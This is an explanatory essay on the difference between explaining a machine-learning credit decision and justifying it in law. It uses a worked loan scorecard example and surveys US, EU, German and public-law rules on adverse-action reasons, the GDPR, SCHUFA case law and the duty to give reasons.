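# Explaining machine learning decisions and justifying them in law

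## Explaining a model's decision and justifying it

The law may entitle people to reasons when a lender uses machine learning to refuse them a loan, or when a model helps an employer reject their job application or a public body turn down their benefit claim. Computer scientists have developed many methods for describing how such a model reached its result. A court or regulator will often also want to know whether the result rests on grounds that the law accepts. Both inquiries are called "explanation", and they are easiest to tell apart in a case small enough to check by hand.

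### A refused loan

The case is invented. A lender scores applicants on four factors, a factor being one fact about a case that a model or a decision-maker takes into account (in machine learning the usual word is "feature"). The lender adds up the points and approves the loan at 100 or more. One applicant scores as follows, with less debt earning more points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Maximum |
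|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | 50 |
| Payment record | 20 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 |
| Level of debt | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 160 |

Suppose a lender adds up an applicant's points on a scorecard and refuses the loan because the total is 20 points short. Real scorecards have the same form. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes statistical credit scoring as a system that gives each fact about a consumer a point value, adds the values and bases the decision on the sum.

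The applicant could ask three questions about the refusal: which factors affected the result, why the model weights them as it does (income can earn 50 points but length of residence only 25), and why these facts are proper grounds for refusing anyone a loan.

The applicant can use the scorecard to work out only which factors moved the result. Compared with full marks, the applicant lost 28 points for income, 25 for payment record, 15 for length of residence and 12 for debt. To learn where the weights came from, the applicant would have to look at the past loans from which the lender built the card and the choices the lender made while building it. Whether a lender may properly hold a recent move against a borrower depends on the law and on facts that the card leaves out, such as whether length of residence is a proxy for national origin, which US lenders may not consider.

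Selbst and Barocas similarly distinguish describing a model's rules from explaining why the rules are what they are. They think both law and computer science have concentrated on description. In the US, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with its principal reasons, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. EU law, by contrast, also requires disclosure of the "logic" of an automated assessment.

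### How a model learns

A model is a procedure, learned from past cases, that turns facts about a new case into a score or a classification. In a technical specification on explainability, the international standards organisations ISO/IEC (2025) define machine learning as optimising a model's parameters so that its behaviour reflects data or experience. In the scorecard, the parameters are the points.

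Suppose the lender learned the points from its own records. It would start with several thousand old loans, each listed with the borrower's four factors and whether the borrower repaid. A training program scores these loans with initial points, measures how badly the scores separate the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, and changes the points a little to reduce the error. It repeats this until further changes bring no improvement. If the card gives income 50 points and length of residence 25, those weights fitted the old loans best, and nobody had to decide that income should count for twice as much.

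The lender would also hold back some of the old loans and measure the model's errors on them. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that this test gives a reliable estimate of future performance only if the test set is large enough and the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. They also note that the test works equally well on a model that nobody understands. A lender can therefore have good evidence that its model predicts default without being able to explain how it does so.

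The lender, rather than the training process, decides which facts to record, what counts as a bad loan and where to set the cut-off. Explaining the score therefore only partly explains the refusal, because with a cut-off of 80 the same applicant would have got the loan with the same score.

### Why many models cannot be read directly

Four factors are more than anyone can plot on a graph, yet the scorecard is easy to follow, because it only adds. One more point for income raises the total by one, whatever the applicant's debts. Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that affect how well a person can follow a model:

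- linearity: the output changes at a steady rate as a factor changes;
- monotonicity: the output always moves in the same direction as a factor rises;
- continuity: a small change in a factor never produces a sudden jump;
- dimensionality: the number of factors that the model considers.

A model with many factors and none of the first three properties may be what they call inscrutable, meaning that its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot inspect them in practice. Even if the owner publishes every line of the model and an expert studies it, neither may be able to predict what it will do with a new applicant. Deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of calculation, are the standard example. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for bank regulators, says these networks can have thousands of parameters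 interacting in non-linear ways, sometimes more parameters than data points. It cites research on cognitive load suggesting that people can grasp only about seven rules at once.

A person can read a model's rules and still not understand why they make sense. Selbst and Barocas describe a real credit scorecard, reported by the legal scholar Winnie Taylor in 1980, that gave odd points for length of residence. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had stayed between six months and a year and five months got 30, and those who had stayed between a year and a half and three years and five months got 27. Applicants could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Anyone can look up an applicant's points in such a table, but there is no sensible explanation of why a borrower should become a worse risk by staying put and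 then a better one. Selbst and Barocas call a relationship like this nonintuitive, and describing the rule more clearly does not make it less so. They add that US credit models at the time they wrote seemed to avoid such oddities, probably because lenders had to give reasons.

The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops in 2025 with 13 of the banks it supervises. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring, and none used generative AI for it. Staff generally made the decision with the model's help, although some small retail loans went through automatically. Most of the banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, but they had no common understanding of what explaining a model means. The accompanying ECB newsletter noted that it was not yet clear whether logistic regression, a standard statistical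 method for building scorecards, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

Lenders can sometimes predict well with a readable model. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found that, on loans from the US platform Lending Club, readable models performed comparably to a black-box model while using only 10 factors, 88.5% fewer than the black-box model.

### Four kinds of explanation

A self-explaining model is one whose explanation is part of how it computes its prediction. The scorecard is self-explaining because the lender can show the applicant the same points it added up to get the score. A post-hoc explanation of a prediction comes from a separate procedure applied to a model that is already trained. If the lender replaced the scorecard with a neural network, an analyst might rerun the applicant's case with different incomes or less debt and build an explanation from the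 changes in the score. ISO/IEC note that post-hoc methods also work on models that people can read, so the analyst could use the same method on the scorecard, but would have little reason to.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the 22, 20, 10 and 28 points this applicant got. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all cases: income can earn any applicant up to 50 points, payment record up to 45, and so on. The two can point to different factors. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a model that generally puts half its weight on income, although credit history determines the result in one particular case. The same could happen with the loan scorecard, where income carries the most points overall. If an applicant with full points for income and none for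 payment record were refused, the reason would be the payment record.

Put together, these distinctions make four kinds of explanation, which Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, used to sort research on models that handle text. The same division fits the loan:

| | Self-explaining | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The applicant's own points: 22, 20, 10 and 28 | LIME: a simple formula fitted to a complex model's behaviour around this one applicant |
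| Global | The scorecard's full list of points, or a decision tree that staff can follow from top to bottom | A short decision tree fitted to a neural network's results on thousands of applications |

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each through the complex model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula's weights serve as the explanation. In text models, the best-known local self-explaining method uses attention, the weights that the network computes for the input words as it makes a prediction. Researchers disagree about how much those weights explain. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues sorted, 46 offered local explanations, and 35 of those were self-explaining.

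Post-hoc methods are common in finance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by two UK regulators in which SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) was one of the most widely used techniques. SHAP gives each factor a number, called an attribution, for how much it moved a prediction away from a reference point. The reference point comes from a reference group, the cases with which the method compares the applicant. The losses of 28, 25, 15 and 12 points given earlier are simple attributions, with an imaginary applicant on full marks as the reference. Using the average successful applicant as the reference would give different numbers for the same refusal.

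A counterfactual explanation states a change in the facts that would have changed the result. For example, the refused applicant would have been approved with 20 more points for income.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model did, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a human reader, even if it is unfaithful. If the lender's letter gave "too much debt" as the main reason for the refusal, most people would believe it, because they expect lenders to worry about debt. But the applicant lost fewer points on debt than on anything else, and full marks for it would have raised the total only to 92. A letter that named income and payment record would be more faithful, since full marks for either would have raised the total above 100.

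An explanation can also be true but unconvincing. A lender using the old scorecard that Taylor described could truthfully tell applicants that they scored 12 points lower for having lived at one address for two years than if they had just moved in, but few would find that convincing.

The risk that an explanation misrepresents a decision is greatest with post-hoc methods, because a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model has made its prediction. Danilevsky and colleagues warn that a simple stand-in model, such as the formula LIME fits, may work completely differently from the model it is meant to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn bank supervisors that explanations can misrepresent the model's actual decision and that misleading ones can look plausible. Some of this mismatch is deliberate, since ISO/IEC says an explanation for an end user can favour comprehension,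 and what the user can control, over faithfulness to the model's inner workings. That may be sensible in advice on how to get a loan next year, but it is harder to defend in a statement of why the lender refused one. An applicant who sees only the letter cannot tell which kind of explanation it gives.

### Explanation and justification

Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't establish whether the lender was entitled to refuse. Yeung and Weller (2018), in *How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, describe an explanation as the reasons that answer the question "why did you decide that?" These reasons are the factors the decision-maker considered, their weight, and how the decision-maker combined them. A justification is an argument that the decision was right or lawful, including why each factor is a proper ground for it. According to Yeung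 and Weller, the decision-maker must show that it had legal authority to decide, considered no forbidden factor, and reached a decision within the bounds the law allows. Public officials must also show that they followed the required procedure.

For the loan, "you scored 80, you needed 100, and your income and payment record lowered your score most" is an explanation. A justification would have to add, among other things, that the lender may lawfully judge applicants on how long they have lived at their address. Yeung and Weller conclude that a decision-maker needs an explanation to establish a legal justification, but that an explanation alone is not enough. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) accepts that LIME and SHAP can help people understand a model's output, but denies that the contributions they assign to factors automatically amount to legal or ethical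 justification.

Górski illustrates the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it with court judgments. Readers expect a judgment to set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal provisions and an argument connecting them, not the judge's neural activity or stray thoughts during the hearing. Górski wants borrowers to receive a similar justification, and reads the EU's right to explanation broadly enough to require it. Others read the right more narrowly, and it is disputed whether a technical explanation could ever provide such a justification.

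Official terminology blurs the distinction. In the ISO/IEC specification, a "justification" is information sufficient to choose a given decision, whether or not it affected the system. An unpaid court judgment could justify the refusal in this sense even though the scorecard did not use it and the lender did not rely on it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses "explanation" broadly. Its *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types, including fairness and impact on the individual, which many lawyers would treat as matters of justification.

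Writers also disagree about what needs justifying. Huang and Grote focus on whether the use of a model as a whole is justified for everyone it might affect, which depends on whether the model is reliable, fair and based on legitimate considerations. They treat a challenge to one decision separately, as a matter of contestability, and acknowledge that others think a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. The difference matters to the refused applicant if, for example, the scorecard is accurate and lawful, but the 20 points for payment record reflect a missed payment by somebody else with the same name. The lender could then justify using the scorecard but not this refusal.

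## What lenders and other companies must tell the person refused

A refused applicant may ask which factors counted, why they had those weights, and why they are proper grounds for refusal. How many of these questions the lender must answer depends mainly on where it operates. A US lender only has to name the main factors. In the EU, the applicant can often also find out how the model weighed them. A German law in force since 20 November 2026 restricts the facts that some scores may use.

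### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is a US statute from the 1970s against discrimination in lending. It requires a lender that refuses credit to a consumer to send its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, contains the details. A lender cannot give only the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score as the reason, as in "you scored 80 and needed 100".

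The official guidance on what counts as a reason is in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. Four of the comments set the standard:

- **9(b)(2)-1:** The lender must disclose the principal reasons. There is no fixed number, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- **9(b)(2)-2:** The reasons must relate to, and accurately describe, the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
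- **9(b)(2)-3:** The lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
- **9(b)(2)-4:** If the lender used a scoring system, it may give only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

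For the example loan, a notice listing "income, payment record, length of residence" could meet the legal requirement. The applicant would not learn how many points they lost on each factor or how far their total fell short. They might not even learn which way a factor counted. On the old scorecard Taylor described, "length of residence" could mean that the applicant's stay was too short or too long. The lender can also choose between several methods of picking the principal reasons, and these do not always pick the same ones.

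The second and fourth comments require the reasons to be faithful but don't require them to be plausible. A lender would break the rule if it cited the applicant's debts only because that sounded sensible, but would comply if it truthfully cited the age of a car, however odd that looked. The US notice therefore answers only the first of the applicant's three questions.

Many lenders combine a model with a human decision, which the CFPB comments also cover. If the model rejects the applicant, the reasons must come from the model. If the applicant passes the model but an employee refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If the score neither passes nor fails the applicant and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both.

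A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. These disclosures do not satisfy the lender's duty under ECOA. A lender that turned down an applicant over unpaid debts must say so, and mentioning that it consulted a credit report is not enough.

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In May 2022 it said that a lender cannot avoid giving specific reasons by claiming that its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. In September 2023 it added that a lender cannot tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real reason is something else. It is uncertain how firmly the bureau's present leadership would enforce that reading. But lenders would owe accurate and specific reasons even if the bureau withdrew the circulars, because the duty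 comes from the regulation they interpret.

### The effects test

US law could make a lender justify using a factor, but through discrimination claims that were unconnected to the refusal letter. ECOA forbids discrimination on grounds including race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised that a lender could break this rule unintentionally. Lawyers call this the "effects test", or disparate impact. The US Supreme Court developed it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Regulation B had referred to it since 1977.

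Suppose the example lender gave points for length of residence and so refused many more people born abroad, because they had moved more recently. Under the test, a claimant would first have to show that the factor had this disproportionate effect on people of a particular national origin. The lender could then answer that the factor met a legitimate business need, for instance by showing that recent movers defaulted more often. The claimant could still win if the lender could reasonably have met the same need with a less unequal effect, perhaps by dropping length of residence and relying more on payment record.

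A lender facing such a claim had to explain why it used the factor and why using it was worth the harm, which comes close to answering the applicant's third question. It might also have had to justify the weight it gave the factor, since a smaller weight might have served the lender nearly as well.

The CFPB removed the test in a rule published in the Federal Register on 22 April 2026 (volume 91, page 21,620) and effective from 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, sets out the old and new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under the new version, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. A lender whose training program happened to give length of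 residence 25 points would be hard to hold liable under that standard, because nobody chose the weight.

The bureau argues that ECOA's wording does not support the effects test and that the regulation has to follow the statute. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the statute on *Griggs*, and that for about 50 years regulators and courts accepted the test and Congress did not change it. It also points out that in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which has similar language, allows disparate impact claims. This is a good argument by analogy, but the case concerned a different statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule, without asking it to suspend the rule in the meantime.

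Borrowers still have other ways to claim disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other home-related loans, some state laws allow these claims, and a court could reject the bureau's reading of ECOA. The new rule did not change the adverse action notice, so a US applicant refused a personal loan will get the same list of factors as before, but has lost one of the few ways to make the lender justify them.

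### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to explain slightly more than a US notice does. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk uses include scoring people's creditworthiness and filtering job applications, so the right could help people who were refused a loan or a job interview.

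The "main elements" of a decision sound much like its principal reasons. An explanation of the system's role would also cover whether the score alone determined the decision or an employee weighed it against other things. Regulation B does not require lenders to disclose that. The wording does not clearly oblige a lender to disclose how much each factor counted.

The EU planned to apply these rules from August 2026 but postponed those for high-risk uses. Credit scoring will count as high-risk only from December 2027, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026). Article 86 depends on that classification, so in practice a refused borrower cannot rely on it until then. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and data protection and consumer credit law often provide it for loans.

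### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR has no special rule for refused loans. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person has explicitly consented, or where EU or national law allows the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

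Article 15(1)(h) gives someone subject to an automated decision the right to ask the company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. If the example lender refused the loan automatically, both articles would clearly apply. It is less clear how they apply when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan.

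The EU's Court of Justice dealt with that problem in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit reference agency, holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual data and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

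The court held that the agency's calculation of the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant might get no explanation of the score. The lender usually could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would not have to because it had not refused the loan.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what the agency must then explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, to explain the logic behind it. A federal court largely agreed, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing further at the enforcement stage, according to Taylor Wessing's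 *ECJ on scoring* (2025). The customer sued again in Vienna, and the court there asked the Court of Justice how detailed the information must be and how far trade secrets protect it.

The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

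A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. A national rule that generally exempts trade secrets from disclosure conflicts with the GDPR.

The same right applies outside lending. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain to several drivers the logic behind its decisions to block their accounts, because human involvement in those decisions had been little more than symbolic. In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million, partly for making it unnecessarily hard for drivers to request their data.

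In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the circumstances in which companies may make automated decisions, which would be more convenient for lenders. But the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, still applied the existing prohibition in its *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), issued on 26 November 2026.

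### Proving that the score led to the refusal

National courts have since had to decide whether people can ask for an explanation of a score that may never have harmed them. In Austria, a mail-order company looked up a customer's credit score in April 2019 to see whether it could safely offer him payment by instalments or invoice. Two years later, the customer asked the credit agency for his data. A federal court found that a bad score could lead to automatic refusal of these payment methods, and considered this enough to entitle him to an explanation.

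Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, set that ruling aside on 11 June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone made a concrete decision about the customer, or what effect it had on him. The mere possibility of a decision is not enough under Article 15(1)(h).

Germany's Federal Court of Justice imposed the same condition on 21 October 2026, in four nearly identical cases against SCHUFA. In the leading case, described in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), SCHUFA had sent a man a letter in October 2023 listing the scores it had given companies over the previous year. For enquiries from the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain why in the letter.

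The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more and thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the claimant. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a score significantly affects someone only if a third party relies heavily on it when deciding whether to enter, perform or end a contract. It therefore set aside the Dresden rulings and sent all four cases back.

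The Federal Court of Justice made this condition much easier to prove, however, because a borrower can hardly know how a bank used a score internally. In its view, six other higher regional courts had asked too much of claimants on this point. A claimant now only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision about a contract followed soon after. A court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on that. SCHUFA cannot do so merely by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight a bank gave the score.

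The presumption might not have helped the Austrian customer. He had shown that a company looked up his score, but the lower court had made no finding that the company then refused him anything. The borrower in the example would not have this problem if the lender had obtained an outside score just before refusing the loan.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption, calling it a "lightning and thunder" rule because if a refusal follows a score, the score probably caused it. But Hubrig objects that people can look into the calculation only after they have lost the loan or the flat, and so cannot challenge a bad scoring system before it harms them. The objection is sound for the calculation, but people can request the data that SCHUFA stores about them without waiting for a refusal. That should be enough to catch a simple error, such as a debt that belongs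 to somebody else.

SCHUFA says that it calculates a "base score" only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to companies. The leading claimant's base score was 20.22%. If the Dresden court accepts this, then under the ruling nobody will have a GDPR right to an explanation of the base score, because no lender can have relied on it.

### How much of the calculation the applicant can see

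Some German courts had required detailed explanations before the October ruling. In April 2025 a regional court, the LG Bayreuth (2025), ordered a credit agency to explain which data affected a woman's score, how, and with what weight. It held that trade secrets did not prevent this disclosure. It also accepted that people could claim compensation for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque automated processing can cause.

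In November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the first SCHUFA case to the Court of Justice, ruled on SCHUFA's explanation to a borrower whose loan application failed after SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found the explanation unlawful because it was generic and did not set out the specific factors and weights behind the score.

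The Federal Court of Justice took a similar view of what the explanation must contain, even though SCHUFA formally won. SCHUFA's letters had rated each type of data, such as past payment problems, recent credit applications and the length of the person's credit history, on a scale from "++" down to minus signs. If the score counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA also had to explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weighted the types of data. It also had to address obvious puzzles, such as why results for the same bank varied widely.

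Germany's top civil court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that disclosing all this would expose a protected algorithm. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that, according to the written reasons, the agency cannot refuse simply by calling its method a business secret. But the court did not go as far as Bayreuth. A court or authority must weigh the interests in each case and could still decide that some details should stay secret.

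If these standards applied to the example loan, a letter marking income and payment record with a minus sign would be inadequate. The lender could comply fairly easily by sending the applicant the points for each factor, the maximum available, and an explanation of how it awards them. The applicant would then know the weights but probably not the reasons for them. The court ruled out one way of asking for those reasons. Pfitzer reports that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of a score's *Aussagekraft* (how informative it is), because information about the scientific soundness of a scoring model goes beyond the right of access.

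The GDPR right therefore covers the first of the applicant's questions and about half of the second. It lets people find out what the weights are and how the company applied them to their data, but not whether the weights are any good. This also makes it harder to read the right as broadly as Górski does.

### New rules for consumer credit

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) fills a gap in the GDPR. The GDPR's Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but in most of the banks the ECB surveyed, staff made the decision with a model's help. Article 18(8) of the directive applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision.

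The borrower can then ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effect on the decision. The borrower can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Member states have had to apply their laws implementing the directive since 20 November 2026. The German law also covers small loans and buy-now-pay-later schemes, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*.

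This is probably the most useful EU right for the applicant in the example. They would not have to show that the decision was wholly automated or that the lender relied heavily on somebody else's score. The explanation must concern the applicant's own assessment, and they can use the review to argue that a recent move is a poor reason to refuse a loan. The lender has to listen to that argument, but Article 18(8) does not expressly require it to justify each factor in reply. Another paragraph of the article limits the kinds of information the lender may use.

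Germany used the law implementing the directive to introduce a rule on scoring as well, § 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act. The text is in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). It permits certain automated decisions based on scores, but only if the scores do not use:

- a person's age, sex or name;
- sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin;
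- data from social networks;
- payments into and out of bank accounts;
- address data.

A company must be able to show, using a scientifically recognised statistical method, that the remaining data are relevant to predicting the behaviour in question. The example lender's first problem would be length of residence. If this counts as address data, the lender must remove it from the score, however well it predicts default. Otherwise, the lender must be able to prove that it predicts default. The lender could still use income, but could not work it out from the applicant's bank transactions.

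These limits partly answer the third question, because the legislature has declared some factors improper and requires evidence for the rest. Statistical relevance is a fairly weak justification, because a factor can predict default and still be an unfair reason to refuse someone. The lender must have the evidence but does not have to send it to the applicant.

That list is still longer than anything in the GDPR. On request, whoever calculates the score must disclose:

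- the personal data and criteria used;
- the relative weight of the categories and individual criteria that influence the score most strongly;
- the *Aussagekraft* of the particular score;
- the scores calculated and who received them.

Two of these items resemble what the Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose: the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and the score's *Aussagekraft*. The Federal Court of Justice found both expressions too vague. An order has to be precise enough for someone to check whether SCHUFA has obeyed it, but a statute can leave the courts to work out what its terms mean, as they will now have to do. The old rulings also offer less guidance because SCHUFA began introducing a new score in March 2026.

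It is less clear how many scores § 37a covers. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the consumer federation vzbv, describes it as the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring. The Datenschutzkonferenz reads it much more narrowly, as an exception to the prohibition in Article 22 that provides no legal basis for processing data. On that view, it applies directly only to automated decisions, because the Court of Justice has held that national law cannot add its own conditions for lawful processing. A lender using scores in other ways must then find a legal basis elsewhere in the GDPR, although it should take the German lists into account when weighing its interests against the applicant's.

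The narrow reading could also limit who can ask for the weights. If § 37a applies only where Article 22 does, and Article 22 requires a decision that actually affected the person, applicants may again have to wait until somebody turns them down. § 37a does not mention a refusal, so without this limit anyone with a score might seem entitled to the information, which would meet Hubrig's objection.

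The duties are as follows, from the least demanding to the most:

| Rule | When it applies | What the company must tell the person | Which questions it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | A lender refuses credit | The principal factors, accurately stated | Which factors |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | In practice from December 2027, to significant decisions based on a high-risk system, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Which factors |
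| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | A solely automated decision, including a score on which a lender relied heavily, on request | Which data the company used, how it rated them and how it weighted them | Which factors and what the weights are, but not why |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) (EU) | Since 20 November 2026, to consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing, on request | The logic, risks and effect of the processing, with a right to a review | Which factors and how they affected the decision; the borrower can dispute whether they are proper grounds |
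| § 37a, Federal Data Protection Act (Germany) | Since 20 November 2026, to scores used in automated decisions, on request | Data, criteria, the most important weights, how informative the score is, and who received it | Which factors and what the weights are; limits on the data partly settle which grounds are proper |

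## What public authorities and courts must give as reasons

A private lender can generally refuse whom it likes, and owes reasons only where a law such as Regulation B or the GDPR requires them. A public authority can act only under a power the law gives it. To show that it stayed within that power, it has to state the facts it found, the rule it applied and how the rule led from those facts to the decision. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020) add in *Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning* that citizens cannot switch to another administration the way customers who dislike one bank's criteria can try another bank.

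Suppose the lender in the example were a municipal loan fund, and a statute let it lend to residents who "can reasonably be expected to repay". "You scored 80 and needed 100" would be a poor reason, because the statute contains no mention of a score. The fund would have to state what the applicant earns and which payments they missed, and explain why someone in that position cannot reasonably be expected to repay. It would also have to show that length of residence is relevant to the statutory test, or leave it out. The applicant would then know why these facts are proper grounds for refusal, which a US notice leaves unexplained.

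When authorities give reasons, they can easily leave out the link between the facts and the rule. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Danish municipality that refused to extend a man's sickness payments, citing only a new declaration from his doctor. The Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the municipality for not explaining how the new declaration differed from the old one or why the difference justified the refusal.

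### The duty to give reasons in Europe

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights require EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions. According to Olsen and colleagues, the same rule binds member states when they implement EU law. Fink (2021), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice*, takes the test for adequate reasons from the Court of Justice's ruling in *Elf Aquitaine* (C-521/09 P). The reasons must be clear enough for a court to review whether the decision is lawful. They must also tell the person concerned enough to see whether the decision may contain an error, and to challenge it.

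An authority with more discretion has to explain more. Bibal and colleagues give the example of a university degree. If a student has passed every course, the university only needs to say so. Likewise, if the statute told the loan fund to lend to anyone with 100 points, the applicant's points and the total would be nearly enough to explain a decision, but they would not be enough if the statute set a test of reasonable expectation.

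The courts, however, review decisions that involve wide discretion less closely. Fink notes that the EU courts check them only for a manifest error of assessment. The stated reasons matter more in these cases because the judges do not decide the matter afresh and have little else to examine.

Countries differ on when public authorities must give reasons. German authorities must generally explain written decisions, but the law exempts some decisions issued in large numbers or automatically. French authorities must generally give reasons only for unfavourable decisions. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although judges have recognised a growing number of situations in which fairness requires them. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach in *Hentrich v. France* (1994) because the authority's reasons were too general for the applicant to mount a reasoned challenge.

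All of these duties still apply when an authority uses a model. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, stress that authorities must continue to meet the requirements of legality and accountability. The same is true outside Europe. China has not revised its Administrative Licensing Law to cover AI, but Wang (2026), in *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence*, concludes that an authority refusing a licence with AI assistance must still explain why, because Article 38 requires reasons for any refusal. It is less clear how detailed the reasons must be. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* calls the EU duty to give reasons a useful starting point for decisions informed by AI, but finds that it leaves several aspects unclear.

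### Procedural fairness in Canada

Canadian courts reached a similar position through the common law. Lang (2021), in *Reviewing Algorithmic Decision Making in Administrative Law*, traces it to *Baker* (1999), in which the immigration authorities had refused to let a woman apply for permanent residence from inside Canada. The Supreme Court held that fairness sometimes requires written reasons, particularly when the decision matters greatly to the person or a statute gives a right of appeal. What fairness requires in a given case depends on five considerations:

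- the nature of the decision and how the authority makes it;
- the statute under which the authority acts;
- the importance of the decision to the person;
- the person's legitimate expectations;
- the authority's own choice of procedure.

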